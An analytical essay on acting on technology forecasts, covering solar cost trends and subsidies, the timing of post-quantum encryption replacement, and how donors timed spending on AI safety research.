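Muehlhauser reviewed these studies, including one he commissioned from Mullins, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a reader cannot tell a bad forecast from a sensible long shot. There is also usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Forecasters of AI progress now often give probabilities and dates, which makes their record easier to judge.

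For decisions about dangerous technologies, the most serious omission is the technologies that nobody predicted. A success rate helps to estimate the risk of a false alarm because it measures how often predicted technologies arrive, but it does not measure how often technologies arrive without a forecast, which is one way that action comes too late. Kott and Perconti consider such misses just as serious as false predictions, but did not count them. A forecast can also mislead a planner even if it counts as a success under the 30% rule. For example, if a capability is predicted to arrive in 20 years and arrives in 14, preparations that take 15 years will be late even if they began on the day of the forecast.

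Studies of cost trends also have a selection problem. People remember solar power and computer chips because those trends continued. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error formula is therefore best suited to technologies already known to improve, and it may be too optimistic for a new one.

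Way and colleagues report that, unlike solar power, the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. They also note that nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has more recently, then levelled off. Extrapolating that growth would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Farmer and Lafond point out that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, whereas forecasts of solar costs were too high.

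### Trends that respond to action

For much of the period when solar output was growing by 44% a year, solar electricity cost more than electricity from coal or gas, and many people bought panels because governments paid them to. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, well above the market rate. Other customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills. Germany became the world's largest solar market, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories to supply it.

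If Wright's law describes cause and effect, German customers helped bring about the price fall that their government was betting on. Early purchases would have had the most influence, because doubling the total number of gigawatts produced takes only one more gigawatt of panels when the world has made one, but another 100 when it has made 100.

It is hard to know how much of the fall the subsidies caused. If costs follow Moore's law, they fall with time whatever governments do, and the subsidies made no difference. Way and colleagues acknowledge that production does not lower costs directly but accompanies things that do, such as research and effort. Causation also runs the other way, since people buy more panels when prices fall. Production grew so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of time in the price record. For instance, the Smith School's *Impact on solar energy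 costs of tripling renewables capacity by 2030* (2023) associates a tripling of the world's renewable capacity by 2030 with a fall of roughly 40% to 50% in the cost of solar energy. Continuing a 10% yearly decline from 2023 to 2030 would give a fall of about 52%, with no assumption about policy. The subsidies probably did speed up the fall, because manufacturers had little reason to build large factories without buyers.

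The ordinary break-even rule assumes that the decision does not affect whether the technology arrives. When it does, the decision-maker needs two probabilities, p₁ if they act and p₀ if they do not. If cheap solar power is worth V and a subsidy costs C, the subsidy is worth paying for when

p₁ − p₀ > C/V.

If C is 10 and V is 100, the subsidy has to raise the probability of cheap solar power by at least ten percentage points to be worth the money. An increase from 5% to 20% would be enough, even though solar power would probably still not become cheap, but an increase from 90% to 95% would not.

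Waiting is also less useful when progress depends on someone acting. A single household might sensibly wait, since a price that falls 10% a year halves in under seven years. But under Wright's law, the price falls only as cumulative production grows. If every buyer waits, production stops, the price stays where it is, and the evidence they are waiting for never appears.

Because Germany went early, its customers were still paying the guaranteed rates for the oldest and most expensive panels long after new ones had become much cheaper. Buyers in other countries got the cheaper panels without having paid for the early ones. The bet looks much better for the world than for German customers. Way and colleagues estimate that switching rapidly to clean energy now would save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting the climate benefits. They reached similar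 conclusions using Moore's law, so their case for switching now does not depend on whether subsidies caused the earlier fall in costs.

People want a dangerous technology to advance more slowly, but acting on the trend may speed it up. AI developers who spend more on training because they expect more capable models help make that expectation come true. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving and would cause a loss of 100, and a preparation that costs 10 would avert 60 of that loss. If preparing doesn't affect the chance of arrival, it is worthwhile when that chance is above 10/60, or about 17%, as it is here. But if the preparation also spreads knowledge that raises the chance to 30%, the expected loss, including the cost of preparing, is 0.3 × 40 + 10 = 22, compared with 20 for doing nothing.

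A warning can also slow a trend, for example by persuading a government to restrict the technology. The forecast will then look like a false alarm. To score it fairly, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

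## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree about when anyone will. Governments and companies have begun to replace the vulnerable encryption anyway, because replacing it takes years and because an eavesdropper can copy data today and read it once the machine exists. Unlike forecasters of solar power, planners have no price record to extrapolate, so they have to judge how fast quantum hardware is improving and how large a machine the attack needs. Estimates of that size have fallen sharply.

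### How a quantum computer would read today's messages

Two computers that have never been in contact can use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key while others listen. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the published key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who found the two primes could work out the private key, but finding them would take an ordinary computer far too long if the product is 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

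In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a fast way to find a number's prime factors with a quantum computer. His algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four numbers long. Raising 2 to the power of half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a vast number of powers at once and make them interfere like overlapping waves, which reveals the length of the pattern.

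Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer system, relies on a different mathematical problem. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that the number of steps in the best known attack using an ordinary computer grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible keys. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps. Shor's algorithm solves this problem quickly too. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

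Once two computers share a key, they switch to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key at both ends. Quantum computers do not break symmetric encryption if the key is long enough, so an encrypted disk should stay safe, according to Deeplinks' *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026). But an eavesdropper who recorded a whole conversation also has the exchange that set up the key. With a quantum computer, they could break that exchange, recover the key and read everything that followed. Upgrading the encryption later would not protect the recording. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

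### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has left replacement too late. It uses three lengths of time:

- X is how long the data must stay secret.
- Y is how long it takes to replace the encryption.
- Z is how long it will be until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

Suppose the organisation starts today. It keeps sending data under the old encryption until it finishes in year Y. The last of that data must stay secret for another X years, until year X + Y. If the machine arrives before then, anyone who copied the data can read it while it still matters. There is therefore already a problem when

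X + Y > Z.

Rearranging the inequality gives the latest safe starting date, which is Z − X − Y years from now.

Suppose a hospital must keep its medical records secret for 50 years (X), replacing its encryption takes 10 years (Y), and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in 15 years (Z). X + Y is 60 years, far more than Z, so the hospital would have had to start 45 years ago to protect every record. Even replacing the encryption overnight would not protect records that someone has already copied. Starting today still helps because it protects records sent after the replacement is complete. Until the quantum computer arrives, each year of delay exposes another year's records.

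The hospital's computers also rely on digital signatures, which use public-key methods to prove that a software update comes from its real maker. A computer checks the signature when it installs the update. A forger who gets a quantum computer in year 15 cannot change the result of a check made in year 5, so X is close to zero. With Y at 10 and Z at 15, the hospital has five years to spare.

That margin can disappear when the signature check is built into equipment. If a scanner sold today will be used for 20 years and nobody can update the key inside it, Y is at least 20, and the hospital already has a problem. X can also be well above zero for signatures on documents like property deeds, which people may rely on for decades.

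### When the arrival date is uncertain

Nobody knows Z, so it is better to assign a probability to each possible date and estimate how likely the machine is to exist within X + Y years. For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that it exists within 10 years, 50% within 15, 65% within 20 and 90% within 60.

| | X | Y | X + Y | Chance that the machine arrives in time to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
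| Medical records | 50 | 10 | 60 | 90% |
| Signatures on ordinary software | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Signatures checked by long-lived equipment | 0 | 20 | 20 | 65% |

The signatures on ordinary software looked safe when Z was fixed at 15, but there is now a one-in-five chance that a quantum computer arrives before the hospital finishes replacing them. The hospital would face that risk even if it started today, and waiting would increase it.

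Between years 10 and 15, the chance that the machine exists rises by about 6 percentage points a year, so starting a year later raises the risk from 20% to 26%. If forged signatures would cost the hospital 100 and replacement costs 10, the delay has an expected cost of 6. It might save 0.5 in interest by postponing the spending. The hospital could also save the whole 10 if it learned during the year that no machine was coming, but the chance of learning this would have to be about 55% to justify waiting, and under these assumptions there is only a 10% chance that no machine arrives within 60 years.

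The case for quickly replacing the encryption on medical records depends much less on exactly when a quantum computer arrives. If it arrives within about 60 years, but after the hospital could have finished the replacement, a year's delay exposes another year of records. Moving the most likely arrival from 15 years away to 25 would greatly weaken the case for hurrying with signatures but barely change the case for records.

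Mosca's inequality assumes that somebody copies the data and will later think it worth decrypting. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, argues in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that this is a reasonable worry for the NSA, which has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Most people have no such secrets, and Bellovin does not mind if someone reads an old list of Amazon purchases in 75 years. A hospital has more reason to worry than a shopper, but it should also ask whether anyone would use scarce quantum computing time to read its records.

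### Falling estimates of the machine required

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers would have to combine many physical qubits, often hundreds, into each error-corrected "logical" qubit to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. Researchers estimate how many physical qubits the whole attack would need.

Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) reduced the estimate to under a million. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate for elliptic curves.

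| Date | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | About a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The 2019 estimate comes to 160 million qubit-hours (qubits multiplied by running time) and the 2025 estimate to up to 168 million, so the newer attack mostly uses a smaller machine for longer. That still brings the danger closer if building enough qubits is the main obstacle, because an attacker with a valuable target can wait a week.

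The estimates also assume different hardware. The lowest one in the table, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), relies on cat qubits, which are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Cain, Xu and King (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, propose a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits. Experimenters have computed with only hundreds of atoms, though they have trapped more than 6,000 at once. Other designs need many more qubits. For example, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) proposes an atomic machine with half a million.

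A planner who watched only the hardware would have missed much of the change. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, a twentyfold increase would take more than eight years. A paper that cuts the number of qubits required by a factor of 20 shortens the wait by those eight-plus years on the day it appears, but nobody can speed up the replacement of a hospital's equipment that quickly.

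Planners may also see less of this research in future. Babbush and colleagues withheld their method because they think it is now prudent to stop publishing details of better attacks. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets others check their claim without seeing the method (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

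### The deadlines for replacement

Cryptographers had to develop quantum-resistant methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, before anyone could replace the vulnerable encryption. These methods run on ordinary computers. In 2015 the NSA told its partners to prepare for them, but no standard existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran an open process to develop standards and published the first three in August 2024, so nine years of the lead time had passed before most organisations could begin replacing their encryption.

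Under its draft timetable, NIST would discourage the older methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The NSA also set 2035 as the deadline for national security systems. On 25 March 2026 Google set itself a target of 2029. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, it attributed the date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction and to falling estimates of the resources needed to break encryption. It did not predict a code-breaking machine by 2029. Microsoft's target was 2033, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic in *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026).

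In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set earlier deadlines for the government's most important systems, 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. NIST published the final version of its roadmap on 27 October. The roadmap follows the same dates, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026).

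The order puts key exchange before signatures, in line with Mosca's inequality, but Google now gives priority to signatures. Ivezic plausibly suggests this is because the owner of an early quantum computer would have little machine time and would gain more from forging one important signature than from decrypting many old messages. Signing keys also last longer and are harder to replace. But Ivezic notes that Google published little analysis to support the change.

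If the machine arrives in 2041, a 2030 deadline for key exchange will not protect data sent under the old encryption just before the deadline that must stay secret for more than 11 years. Organisations may also move too slowly to meet the deadlines. Ivezic cites a study that estimates the change will take five to seven years for small enterprises, eight to 12 for medium ones, and 12 to 15 or more for large ones. A large company that started in 2026 would finish in 2038 at the earliest, three years after the last federal deadline. Google controls its own browser, phone software and data centres and began experimenting with post-quantum methods in 2016, but it expects the work to take until 2029.

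### Doubts about the evidence

Experimenters have used Shor's algorithm to factor only very small numbers, such as 15 and 21. Sceptics reasonably ask why anyone should replace the world's encryption because of machines this limited. The resource estimates are for machines that nobody has built. These machines would need to keep error rates low across hundreds of thousands of qubits, and engineers have achieved such rates only on small systems.

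The factoring record is nevertheless a poor guide to how much time remains. It may stay close to zero until engineers can correct errors on a large scale, and then rise quickly. In Gidney's 2025 estimates, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 logical qubits, less than twice the 742 needed for a 1,024-bit number, and about six times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. An organisation that waited until a 1,024-bit number was factored to replace its encryption would probably have far too little time left. Progress in error correction would give an earlier warning.

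Some cryptographers also object to the form of Google's evidence. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* examines what the zero-knowledge proof establishes. The proof covers the most expensive step of the attack, which Google's researchers tested on 9,024 inputs. If their circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. That is very strong evidence for this step, but the proof does not cover the complete attack or show that anyone can build the hardware. Other researchers also cannot check the circuit for mistakes, because they do not have access to it. The firm calls Google's result "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive evidence".

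Symbolic Software still advises clients to use post-quantum methods in all new systems. It argues that the cost of moving too early is recoverable, while nobody can make stolen data secret again. Strictly speaking, a company cannot recover what it has spent on engineers, but that loss is limited, and it is smaller for a new system than for one already in use. Symbolic Software and Ivezic both sell advice on replacing encryption, so they have an interest in urgency. Their arguments hold up even if readers don't trust them, because they depend mainly on the long life of the data and the time replacement takes.

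### The risk of an immature replacement

An organisation that moves early may adopt a method that later fails. HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

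The failure did little damage because nobody had deployed HAWK. A company that had built it into its products would have had to replace its signatures twice. In the hospital example, a 20% chance of repeating the whole job would raise the expected cost from 10 to 12, which would not change the decision. It would be much worse if someone broke a new method with an ordinary computer, because organisations that had switched early would then be less safe than those that had waited.

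They can guard against this with a hybrid, which combines an old method and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5% chance of failing over some period and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. This protection lasts only until a quantum computer breaks the old method, but by then cryptographers will have had more time to study the new method. Hybrids are slower, and Ivezic reports that they roughly halved network throughput in tests by a NIST-led group.

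On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the main NIST standards. These standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK also uses lattices but relies on a different problem. The attack needs a quantum computer, and it shows that enlarging these methods in a certain way would increase their security more slowly than cryptographers had believed. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, so the attack has no practical use.

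CIRG advised organisations to keep replacing their encryption, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended hybrids, standards based on more varied mathematics, and systems that let operators switch methods quickly. Its members expect researchers to improve the attack soon but do not know whether any improvement will threaten the standards in practice.

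### The warnings of December 2026

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The new reason was that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography in use. The NSA and two other US bodies added in a joint statement that the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. British and Australian agencies also urged faster replacement (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

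On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, unlike the programming mistakes that AI models also find, which developers can often patch. The companies did not name the affected methods but stated that the NIST post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, which are unrelated to the lattice results of 30 November.

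Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones but accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, infers that someone has significantly weakened smaller elliptic curves, and adds that a reliable source told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was "broken". Cryptographers call a method "broken" if it is weaker than its designers intended, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice. The NSA's list is weak evidence because, as Matishak and Martin point out, the agency had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems in the first place.

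If the attack works on ordinary computers, as some cryptographers suspect, Z for the affected curves no longer depends on quantum hardware. Planners need the date of whichever threat arrives first. If there is a 20% chance within ten years of a quantum computer that can break this encryption and, independently, a 10% chance of a practical attack from AI-assisted mathematics, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. A replacement that resists both is therefore worth more than the quantum threat alone would suggest, and delaying it could be a mistake even if no such quantum computer is built in that time.

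Early movers were partly lucky that the same replacement worked against both threats. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum methods are newer and less studied, which might make them more vulnerable to AI. If the AI companies had found a practical attack on lattices instead, organisations that had switched without a hybrid would have been the most exposed. Some organisations that followed earlier NSA advice were less lucky. In 2005, according to SMBlog, the agency urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Some that did now use curves on the NSA's list of methods to find and remove, while those that kept RSA with long enough keys have an acceptable stopgap.

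Some preparations would have been useful whichever method failed. An organisation that has listed where it uses encryption, and has made its systems easy to change, can respond to a weakness in RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. This resembles the low-cost first step that Sunstein recommends for keeping later options open, because it shortens Y, the time a later replacement would take, without relying on a prediction of which threat will arrive. Encryption fixed in hardware can't be changed so easily, so buyers of that equipment have to choose carefully before they know which threat will come first.

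The new warnings have already brought deadlines forward. NIST (2026) told organisations on 3 December to speed up, starting with their most critical systems, and plans to publish an earlier date for retiring the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. Few hospitals could move that quickly. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed replacement costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems out of service. Organisations that began early because of quantum computers have less left to replace in a hurry.

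## Funding AI safety research before advanced AI existed

From about 2014, a small number of donors and researchers had to decide, before advanced AI existed, how much to spend on making it safe. Donors did not know when it would arrive, how it would work or what research would make it safer, whereas a hospital preparing for quantum computers knows which encryption it has to replace.

In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, began working on AI safety in 2015. A year later it estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. As Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, few other philanthropists were involved and there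 were not many obvious things to fund. It was unclear, for instance, whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe less likely or would favour countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutions and training, and supported people who disagreed with one another.

Most people who worked on AI policy did not work on transformative AI. *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) calls their reasons understandable: the subject was speculative, it lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and progress might be impossible until later. The last reason matters even to someone who accepts the estimated 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. If only one early project in ten suited the systems people eventually built, a typical project had about a 1% chance of being useful by 2036.

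### Which kinds of work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does most to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He described five effects that influence the answer.

| Effect | Why timing matters | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see a distant problem less clearly, so early work may miss it | Leaving specific research until later |
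| Course setting | A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes | Choosing priorities early |
| Self-improvement | Skills and good organisation pay off for longer | Training early |
| Growth | Early money and recruits can bring in more of both | Fundraising and recruiting early |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that cannot run side by side | Starting long chains of research early |

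Someone who spent a decade on one approach to AI safety might learn that another danger mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour of early recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, at least until most of the people likely to join had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

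Some research has serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so it needs a lead time that money cannot shorten. Builders, similarly, cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

He advised the field to spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or attracts supporters. These exceptions are sensible, but so broad that a funder could defend almost any early project as a contribution to growth.

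### Two models of early and late arrival

Ord's advice depended on having decades to prepare. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how that advice should change if human-level AI might arrive much sooner. He compared safety work for "AI soon" (within 20 years) with work for "AI later" (20 to 70 years away).

His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it, whether the total rises from 10 researcher-years to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year is then worth less the larger the eventual total. The value of work on AI soon, divided by the value of work on AI later, is

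(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

S stands for soon and L for later. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is the relevance of present work to it, and r is the total effort it will have received by the time people need a solution.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially. Raising the work done so far by 1% then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. If h is the work done so far, the ratio becomes

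(p_S / p_L) × (h_L / h_S).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
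| Effort so far, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work on AI soon is worth more than three times as much as work on AI later. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on AI later is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on AI soon.

The models give different results because only in the first do the extra decades of research dilute early work. Suppose work on the scenario where AI arrives soon will total 100 researcher-years, and work on the scenario where it arrives later will total 1,000. In the first model, one more researcher-year adds 1% to the smaller total and 0.1% to the larger one, which gives the early scenario a tenfold advantage. In the second model, early work grows along with everything else, so the early scenario keeps only the threefold advantage of having received less attention so far,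 which is too small to make up for its lower probability.

Assuming AI arrives within the 70 years, the median estimates favor work on AI soon if the chance of early arrival is above about 6% in the first model, or above 25% in the second. The researchers' median estimate corresponds to an 18% chance, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

The estimates varied too much for the medians to support a firm conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest estimate for every ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. In the second model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He had made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He therefore concluded only that both kinds of work deserved support and that work on AI arriving soon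 probably deserved more than it was getting.

He also suspected that people avoided working on scenarios in which AI arrives soon because they feared embarrassment. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

### How fast donors should spend

A donor who has chosen what to fund still has to decide how much to keep for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder divides it between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings, aiming to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well.

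Saving is attractive to a funder because the money grows, at first by 20% a year and eventually by 8.5%. But influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and AGI may arrive before the funder has spent the money. Concentrating the research in a few years is also inefficient, since doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more progress. As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

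The best average rate of spending between 2022 and 2030 depended on when AGI had an even chance of having arrived and on how hard it would be to make safe:

| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% a year | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5–6.5% |

If AI safety is a hard problem and AGI is far off, modest spending now would achieve little, so a funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the level where each extra dollar achieves much more. If the problem is hard but AGI is close, there is no time to save.

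Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year. Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs and found that the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, much closer to existing practice than the headline figure of up to 35%. Compared with a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by 39% in one scenario but by less than 2% in another.

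The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. It does not properly count research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness. A reader of the forum version objected that a discount of 2% a year for disasters unrelated to AI was far too high. A lower discount would favour slower spending.

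The inputs also soon became outdated. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted among sympathetic donors, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after they published. Without his fortune, donors' wealth had grown by roughly 6% or 7% a year since 2015, instead of the 21% they calculated. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, though in their tests it stayed above donors' actual rate. The collapse also showed that savings can disappear while donors wait, a risk the original model left out.

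### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's 2014 essay relied on the experts' median dates. His *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) argues that planners should not organise their work around any single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 but gives a 10% chance that AI won't match top experts at almost everything until after 2050.

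Ord does not think this uncertainty justifies delay, because he expects it to last until AI is already transforming the world. If he is right, waiting for a better estimate of when advanced AI will arrive has little value.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk have become too reluctant to start slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by about 20%. The book is still the better choice if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times the best quick alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He would like governments and academics to prepare more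 for early arrival, but he suspects that specialists may already be planning too heavily around it.

The book calculation leaves out how neglected a problem is, which is the factor that Cotton-Barratt's first model is based on. Ord accepts that fewer people probably work on safety research now than will later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

A research field that takes ten years to build is no help if AI arrives in three. One reader who replied to the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival. The reader sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would cut the value of Ord's book by half instead of a fifth. The reader also argues that early arrival is more dangerous, that a world much like today's is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at early arrival usually remains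 useful if AI comes late.

The claim that early work stays useful is the most doubtful part of this argument. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Training and institutions should stay useful longer, because people can move to new problems.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt's models omit, the value of the future if an AI takeover is prevented. Its two sets of estimates put that value 29% and 54% higher if AI automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a rapid change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Lowering the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

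According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. Donors probably do not, because spending tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two is hard, so the note recommends that they plan for dates nearer 2035. By the note's own account, repeating the exercise on another day could have reversed its estimates. The distinction between researchers and donors is more convincing, since it depends mostly on how long it takes to hire people and set up projects.

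### Leaving questions to more capable AI

Some AI strategists argue that people should postpone many questions, including some of the most important, because AI will soon be able to do far more of the thinking. This is a stronger version of Ord's point about nearsightedness, because later researchers would have vastly more labour to apply to the problem as well as a clearer view of it.

How much this lowers the value of present research depends on how likely the help is to arrive in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise nobody will do any more. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, present work keeps about 1% of its value if the help arrives and all of it if not, which averages to about half. At a 90% chance of help, the average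 is about 11%. A question that AI has an even chance of answering is therefore still worth funding if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the alternative.

It is hard to justify a very high probability that advanced AI will do this preparatory work in time. AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy or strategy, the company that owns the best model may not use it for this work, and the decision may come sooner than expected. Some preparations also take time however good the planning is. A network to detect new pathogens, for example, needs equipment and trained staff. People also cannot rely on an AI system to establish its own trustworthiness, so at least some safety research has to come first.

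### How the early grants turned out

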